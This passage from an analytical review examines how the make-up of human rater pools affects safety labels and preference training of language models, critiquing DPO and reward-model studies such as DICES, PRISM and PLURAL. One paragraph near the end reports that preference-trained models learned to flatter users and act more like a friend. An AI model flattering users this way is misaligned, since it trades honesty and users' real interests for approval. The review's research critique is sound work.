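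Hu and Collier also found only modest gains for individual ratings. On survey questions where traits were more informative, a large model captured 81% of the variation that a regression could explain. The weak results for toxicity or politeness therefore seem to come mainly from the limits of the traits rather than of the models. Newer models may do somewhat better, but they will still be limited by how much a person's age and sex reveal about their ratings.

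### Attitudes, experience and matched samples

Aroyo and colleagues use demographics in DICES as a proxy for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. This loses information, because people of the same age, sex and ethnicity can have had very different experiences. Homan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who often saw others being targeted online were less likely to call a post toxic. Some posts in the five-country study also required local knowledge. To judge them, raters had to know, for example, that "pikey" is a British slur or that the EFF is a South African political party.

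Saakyan and colleagues, summarising earlier work, report that a rater's moral values and past behaviour predict safety labels better than demographic group does. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which traits such as age, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the variation between raters. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) found that personality, as well as age, was related to how people answered questions about hate speech.

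Asking about attitudes doesn't guarantee a better prediction, though. In Hu and Collier's table, raters' traits explain 4.5% of the variation in one task that includes attitudes and 9.7% in another that doesn't. Traits also can't explain some of the variation, because people contradict themselves. Of 19 raters who judged DICES conversations twice, four months apart, 11 changed at least ten of their answers, and one changed 3,199.

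When an attitude drives safety ratings and is only weakly correlated with demographics, demographics can explain little of the disagreement. In a hypothetical population with equal numbers of men and women, suppose that 70% of people who distrust chatbots call a reply unsafe, compared with 30% of everyone else, and that 55% of women and 45% of men distrust chatbots. Distrust would explain 16% of the variation in ratings. Sex would explain 0.16%, because the share calling the reply unsafe would be only 4 percentage points higher among women than among men.

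As with the volunteer pool of technology enthusiasts, having the correct numbers of men and women would not prevent a skewed result. If 70% of a pool distrusted chatbots instead of 50%, the share of "unsafe" ratings would be 58% instead of the true 50%, whereas replacing the whole pool with women would move the result by only 2 points. Pools of paid raters can be skewed in the same way, since paid raters also choose which tasks to accept.

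Matching on demographics is still worthwhile because it is cheap and can prevent the reversals that come from leaving a group out. But it doesn't make a sample representative in attitudes or experience. Random selection from the population would also balance those traits, apart from sampling error and refusals. An organiser who can't do that could at least ask raters about their relevant experience and check whether labels decided by a narrow margin depend on it. Homan and colleagues also recommend recruiting more raters for each item, even if each person rates fewer items.

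## Training models on feedback from different groups

Developers collect safety labels and preference ratings largely to train models, so a skewed pool of raters could affect everyone who uses those models. But a model learns from thousands of ratings at once, many of them contradictory, so training may shrink or widen the differences between groups of raters. Researchers can measure this effect by training copies of one model on ratings from different groups.

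### How DPO learns from ratings

Most of these experiments use DPO, which starts with a model to train and a frozen reference copy of it. Each training example contains a prompt *x*, an answer $y^+$ that a rater preferred and an answer $y^-$ that the rater rejected. If $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the frozen copy's probability, DPO adjusts the model to reduce the loss

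$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all examples, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The two fractions measure how much training has changed the probability of each answer. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The constant $\beta$ limits how far the model drifts from the reference copy, with smaller values allowing more drift.

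Before training, both fractions equal 1 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626 with $\beta=0.1$.

Sample composition matters when raters disagree. If a share *p* of raters prefer the first of two answers, the loss is lowest when training has multiplied the odds of the first answer against the second by

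$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose groups A and B from the invented vote on a rule support the first answer at the same rates as they supported the rule. In the evenly split sample, support is 47.5%, and the ideal solution with $\beta=0.1$ makes the first answer 2.7 times less likely relative to the second. In the sample with 70% from group A, support is 52.5%, and the first answer becomes 2.7 times more likely relative to the second. A change in composition that reverses the majority therefore also reverses the direction of training on that pair of answers.

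Real training normally stops well short of the ideal solution, and few people rate any one pair of answers. The model has to generalise from other prompts, where groups may differ less or in the opposite direction.

### Copies trained on one social group

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, by Ali, Zhao and colleagues, uses 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people recruited through Prolific, about half from the US and half from Germany. Each person rated five answers on five qualities. The prompts all concerned gender and came mostly from collections designed to provoke harmful or biased replies. An uncensored chatbot wrote the answers and was sometimes told to reply as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy.

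The researchers then made copies of seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and trained each copy on one group's ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the copies' answers for toxicity, from 0 to 1, and judged whether each answer showed emotional awareness by recognising the user's feelings. The table gives the average differences across the seven models. The number of participants in the smaller group determined the maximum numbers of ratings.

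| Groups compared | Ratings per copy, at most | Score | Difference | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | 1,040 | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White minus Black | 690 | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |
| Women minus men | 2,550 | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |

A difference of 0.049 means the judge found about five more emotionally aware answers in every hundred. Training on everyone's emotional awareness ratings raised the score by 0.083 over the untrained models, so the gap between the liberal and conservative copies was more than half as large as that increase. For toxicity, training on everyone's ratings lowered the score by 0.242, about seven times the gap between the copies trained on women's and men's ratings.

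The effects were also narrow. Copies trained on women's toxicity ratings were no more or less emotionally aware than those trained on men's, and training on emotional awareness ratings from liberals and white people had no significant effect on toxicity.

If the effect on toxicity is proportional to the share of women among the raters, raising that share from 50% to 60% would lower the score by about 0.0035, which users would be unlikely to notice.

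### Why the copies differed

Before training any models, Ali and colleagues found that ratings differed between groups. They report that men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, meaning that men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower. If a woman had a 50% chance of giving a higher rating, a man's chance would be about 45%. Similarly, if a liberal had a 50% chance of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, a conservative's chance would be 56%, and if a white participant had a 50% chance, a Black participant's would be 59%.

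In all three comparisons, the copies trained on feedback from the group that was harder to please scored better. Demanding raters may give a model more useful guidance because they distinguish between adequate and good answers. But GPT-4o-mini, the AI judge, may instead score answers more as women, liberals and white people would. Conservatives might have found the conservative copies at least as emotionally aware as the liberal ones. Having each group rate answers from both copies would test this, but GPT-4o-mini was the only judge.

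In the extended version, Ali and colleagues report checking the judge, GPT-4o-mini, against two human experts who scored 50 answers. On average, the experts agreed with it 85% of the time. Random errors at that rate would make the groups look more alike than they are. But errors that favoured one group's style could create a difference, and 50 answers are too few to reveal a bias affecting 5% of answers.

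Random variation between training runs is a less likely explanation, because the effects were consistent across the seven models. Ratings of emotional awareness should teach a model nothing about science or history, yet the liberal and conservative copies of the same model differed by up to 2.8 points on a general-knowledge test. Unlike the consistent effects, those differences went in both directions and almost cancelled out over the seven models.

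However, the seven models were not trained on seven separate samples of people. All the copies trained on Black participants' ratings learned from the same 138 people, and a different 138 might have given a different result. The *p*-values don't cover that uncertainty, which could be considerable because members of the same group often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 across the groups, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Training copies on random groups of the same size would have shown how much two models can differ when their raters differ only by chance.

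The comparison by ethnicity may also partly reflect differences between countries, since the white participants came from both the US and Germany and the Black participants were presumably mostly American. Country had no significant effect on any of the five ratings, so this is probably a minor problem.

The findings are limited because the material covered only gender, many of the answers were vicious, and the trained models were all uncensored versions. A commercial chatbot that already avoids insults has less room to improve.

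### Majority votes and other design choices

Several technical decisions had a larger effect on toxicity than the sex of the raters.

| Decision | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale instead of a two-point one | 0.044 |
| All ratings instead of majority votes | 0.084 |
| Training on toxicity alone instead of also on emotional awareness | 0.084 |
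| DPO instead of Group Relative Policy Optimization | 0.139 |

Group Relative Policy Optimization is a training method that generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average scores.

The comparison with majority votes is the most relevant to sample composition, because a majority vote discards minority opinions. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untrained models, while training on the majority rating for each answer reduced it by 0.158. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information that majority voting suppresses.

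Their other results suggest a simpler explanation, that majority voting may have done badly because it discarded ratings, whether or not those ratings came from a minority group. Averaging the ratings for each answer also removes the disagreement, but it worked almost as well as keeping them all (0.229). Picking one person's rating at random worked nearly as well as a majority vote (0.146). Each answer had only 3.1 raters on average, and they rated on a five-point scale. If three raters were each equally likely to choose any point, all three would differ 48% of the time. The software broke ties at random, so many of the "majority" ratings must have been one person's rating picked by chance.

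Training only on answers with unanimous ratings reduced toxicity by just 0.039. Raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, which left about 260 for training, so the small reduction may reflect a lack of data.

The losses from an aggregation rule could therefore outweigh the gains from recruiting a carefully balanced sample. But each answer had so few raters that the experiment can't show how majority voting would compare with other rules if each answer had 50.

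### A panel chosen by lottery

Sana and colleagues tested a more practical question than the effect of a single group's ratings: whether a model improves if its raters match the population. They started with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, in a version with no previous training as a chatbot, and applied DPO to PRISM's ratings in four ways:

- **Full pool:** all 1,394 raters with usable ratings.
- **US sample:** the 230 people in PRISM's US-representative subset.
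- **Panel:** 145 people whom a lottery chose from the full pool to match US adults.
- **Weighted pool:** all 1,394 raters, weighted by their chance of selection for the panel.

The panel had to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category's share had to be within 10% of its target, so a category with 20% of the population needed between 18% and 22% of the panel. The largest panel that could meet all these quotas had 145 members.

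Many panels of that size would qualify, and the lottery gives each a probability. These probabilities are set by LEXIMIN, a method developed for selecting citizens' assemblies. LEXIMIN makes the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Two people with the same seven traits always have the same chance. Sana and colleagues drew one panel from this lottery.

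The weights for the fourth version come from the same lottery. If *S* is the panel, *k* is its size, $L_i$ is the average loss on rater *i*'s pairs of answers and $\pi_i$ is that rater's chance of selection, then the panel's average loss over repeated draws is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in S}L_i\right]=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i\pi_iL_i$$

If the lottery picks someone a fifth of the time, that person counts fully when picked and not at all otherwise. The weighted pool always gives them a fifth of a full share. On average, the panel and the weighted pool therefore train the model towards the same objective.

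The researchers measured the models against the 75 principles in the American public's constitution. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked the answers of the four trained models and the untrained one by how well they followed that principle. It ranked the answers to each question five times, with the answers in random order, for 15,000 rankings in total.

| Training data | Raters | Pairs of answers | Average uses of each pair | Comparisons won |
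|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 61.5% |
| US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 53.0% |
| Weighted pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 50.1% |
| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 48.2% |
| No training | – | – | – | 37.2% |

The last column combines each model's results against the other four. In direct comparisons, the panel's model beat the full pool's model 61.8% of the time (95% interval 60.2% to 63.4%) and the US sample's model 57.6% of the time (56.1% to 59.2%). The weighted pool's model beat the full pool's model only 52.0% of the time (50.6% to 53.4%).

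### Did representativeness cause the gain?

Sana and colleagues conclude that enforcing demographic representativeness makes a model better reflect the values of a representative public. The ranking of these five models is well supported, but its cause is much less certain. Six ways of combining the rankings put the panel's model first, and the order was the same when the researchers repeated the training with smaller models of 1 and 3 billion parameters.

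The weighted pool is the study's best test of whether demographic balance explains the panel's success, because it was weighted toward the same balance as the panel. If balance were the explanation, weighting should have produced most of the gain. The weighted pool scored 2.0 points above an even result against the full pool, about a sixth of the panel's 11.8 points.

Even the 2.0 points may not be due to demographics. In the full-pool version, people who rated more answers count for more, and the weighted version also removes that imbalance. A run that gave every rater equal weight, without using the lottery's probabilities, would separate this change from the demographic one.

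Models trained on objectives that are equal on average can still differ. The single panel drawn by the lottery may have suited the constitution unusually well, or a model may learn differently from a small set of ratings repeated many times. Neither explanation involves matching the US population.

Repeated training on the same pairs is a serious alternative explanation for the models' ranking. Every model received 3,538 updates, enough for two passes through the full pool's 57,750 pairs. The panel's model was trained on each of its pairs about 20 times, and the US sample's model about 12 times. The ranking exactly follows dataset size, with the model trained on the smallest dataset first and those trained on the two largest last.

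Training moved the parameters of the panel's model 15% further than it moved those of the full pool's model, and it moved those of the US sample's model 21% further. The researchers retrained these two models with fewer updates (2,200 for the panel's and 2,100 for the US sample's) so that all the models moved about the same distance. The models' ranking stayed the same and the gaps shrank only slightly. For example, the panel's lead over the full pool fell from 0.53 to 0.50 on a score that counts how many of the other four models a model beats.

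This is good evidence that the size of the change doesn't explain the ranking, especially as the US sample's model had changed the most and still ranked second. Repetition could still explain it, because even with fewer updates the panel's model was trained on each pair about 12 times, compared with twice for the full pool's model.

The panel was also less American than its targets suggest. Of its 145 members, 56 lived in the US, 27 in the UK and the rest elsewhere. A British or Chilean rater can match an American one on age, religion and education without sharing American opinions about how a chatbot should behave. Yet this mostly foreign panel did better on an American constitution than 230 US residents. Sana and colleagues suggest that the lottery may cover scarce demographic categories better than the US sample does. That is possible, but the panel also had 40% fewer pairs of answers,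 so this comparison has the same problem with dataset size as the others.

The constitution may be poorly suited to detecting differences between groups. All its principles had broad support in both opinion groups, so most would probably appeal to people in any demographic group. A model can follow them better by giving clearer, more balanced answers. The untrained version of Llama also had not learned to act as an assistant, so the judge may have partly rewarded basic competence in conversation.

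Training a model on a random panel of 145 PRISM raters would address most of these doubts. The panel would have roughly the same number of pairs and the same repetition as the lottery's panel, but PRISM's usual mix of people. If its model also won about 62% of the time against the full pool, representativeness would explain none of the gain. Sana and colleagues don't report this test, nor do they give results for a second lottery panel, so the intervals around their win rates reflect the choice of questions but not which people the lottery selected. That selection could matter, because random groups of 100 PRISM raters ranked the existing models quite differently from one another, and a panel of 145 is not much larger.

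The lottery's panel had a similar lead over the full pool with all three model sizes, at 0.49, 0.56 and 0.53 on the same score. Those results aren't independent confirmation, because each model learned from the same 145 people. Several panels of each kind would be better than one, and using the 1-billion-parameter model would keep the cost down.

### American and British raters

A smaller, informally published experiment also used PRISM's conversations to test whether a model picks up the habits of its raters' country. The researchers trained four copies of a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, using about 600 pairs of answers each from raters in the US, the UK, Chile and Mexico. They used only the unguided conversations, to keep out discussions of values and controversies.

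The American and British copies wrote in very similar styles. Across 290 answers to neutral prompts, only three of 22 features differed reliably, and about one would pass the usual test by chance. The American copy used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British copy used more question marks. A classifier that used all 22 features to guess which copy had written an answer was right 52.7% of the time. Always guessing "American" would have been right 51.7% of the time, because the American copy wrote 150 of the 290 answers.

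The copies did not adopt their raters' opinions either. On international survey questions, all four were closer to American and British answers than to Chilean or Mexican ones. None had a statistically reliable advantage in matching the answers from its own raters' country.

This is weak evidence against an effect of nationality, because the model was tiny, the datasets were small and the training material was deliberately bland. But it suggests that training a model on a few hundred ordinary preference ratings from one country doesn't give it that country's views on unrelated subjects, at least not strongly enough to outweigh what it had already learned.

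### Training for a particular country or person

Reward models predict which of two answers people will prefer, and developers use them to guide a chatbot's training. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), Oh, Deepak and colleagues adapted a general reward model separately to PRISM raters from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They then tested each version on other raters from the same country.

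Average accuracy rose from 58.6% to 62.1%. In Mexico it rose from 51.6% to 60.9%, but in South Africa it fell from 64.1% to 61.8%. The researchers set aside 15% of each country's raters for testing, which was probably about ten people per country, so large swings are to be expected. The average gain might also come from training on any PRISM data, rather than on data from the same country. The published comparison doesn't test this, because it doesn't include models adapted to one country and tested on another.

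One test by Oh and colleagues suggests that little of the disagreement is a national preference that a model can easily learn. They trained a version only on pairs where a country's raters had disagreed with the general model. Its average accuracy on all the test pairs was 46.9%, worse than chance. If the disagreements had mostly reflected consistent national preferences, training on them should have hurt accuracy less. The best version kept these pairs but gave less weight to the most extreme disagreements, and it reached 63.4%.

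The PRISM-X follow-up also makes large group effects seem unlikely. Kirk and colleagues used ordinary DPO to train a pooled model on everyone's ratings, and the returning participants rated it 4.3 points out of 100 above the untrained model. They rated the version that also learned from each person's own ratings only about 1.5 points above the pooled model. Ratings from people of the same age or sex would probably add even less, because they are less specific to the person. This inference applies only to this method and amount of data, about 40 pairs of answers per person.

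The pooled model had learned in large part to write longer replies, which participants generally preferred. Its opening replies averaged about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the untrained model, and each additional 100 characters raised the odds that a participant would choose a reply by 57%. Adjusting for length removed much of the pooled model's advantage. Both trained models also flattered users more and acted more like a friend. Training seems to pick up widely shared preferences like these more readily than differences between groups, but satisfying these preferences is not necessarily good for users.

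The effects are larger when researchers design the training material to emphasise values. *PLURAL* used language models to turn survey answers from 100 people per country into everyday dilemmas, each with one reply that fitted the person's values and one that contrasted with them. Training Llama 3.1 8B on one country's examples brought its answers closer to that country's cultural profile in a separate survey of managers. The average error fell by 15.7% for Japan, 27.7% for India, and amounts in between for Brazil, Malaysia and Zimbabwe.

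Evaluators in India and Japan also noticed the change. When shown answers from their country's model and the untrained one, Indian evaluators considered the Indian model's answers more typical of their country's values 72% of the time, and Japanese evaluators chose the Japanese model's 71% of the time. Brazilian evaluators chose the Brazilian model's 58% of the time, which was not statistically different from an even split. These figures probably overstate the difference in ordinary use, because the researchers showed evaluators only 36 prompts, selected for the largest gaps between the two models' scores.

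A better match than the untrained model's doesn't show that the choice of country made the difference, because some of the improvement may have come from changes that all five countries' models shared. After DPO training, the models were still much more alike than the countries were, and they kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' profiles. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the preferred answers without contrasting them with rejected ones, kept 30%, so DPO itself seems to remove some of the difference between countries. Asking Indian evaluators to compare the Indian model with the Brazilian one would show how much of the improvement was specific to India, but the published comparisons don't include that pairing.
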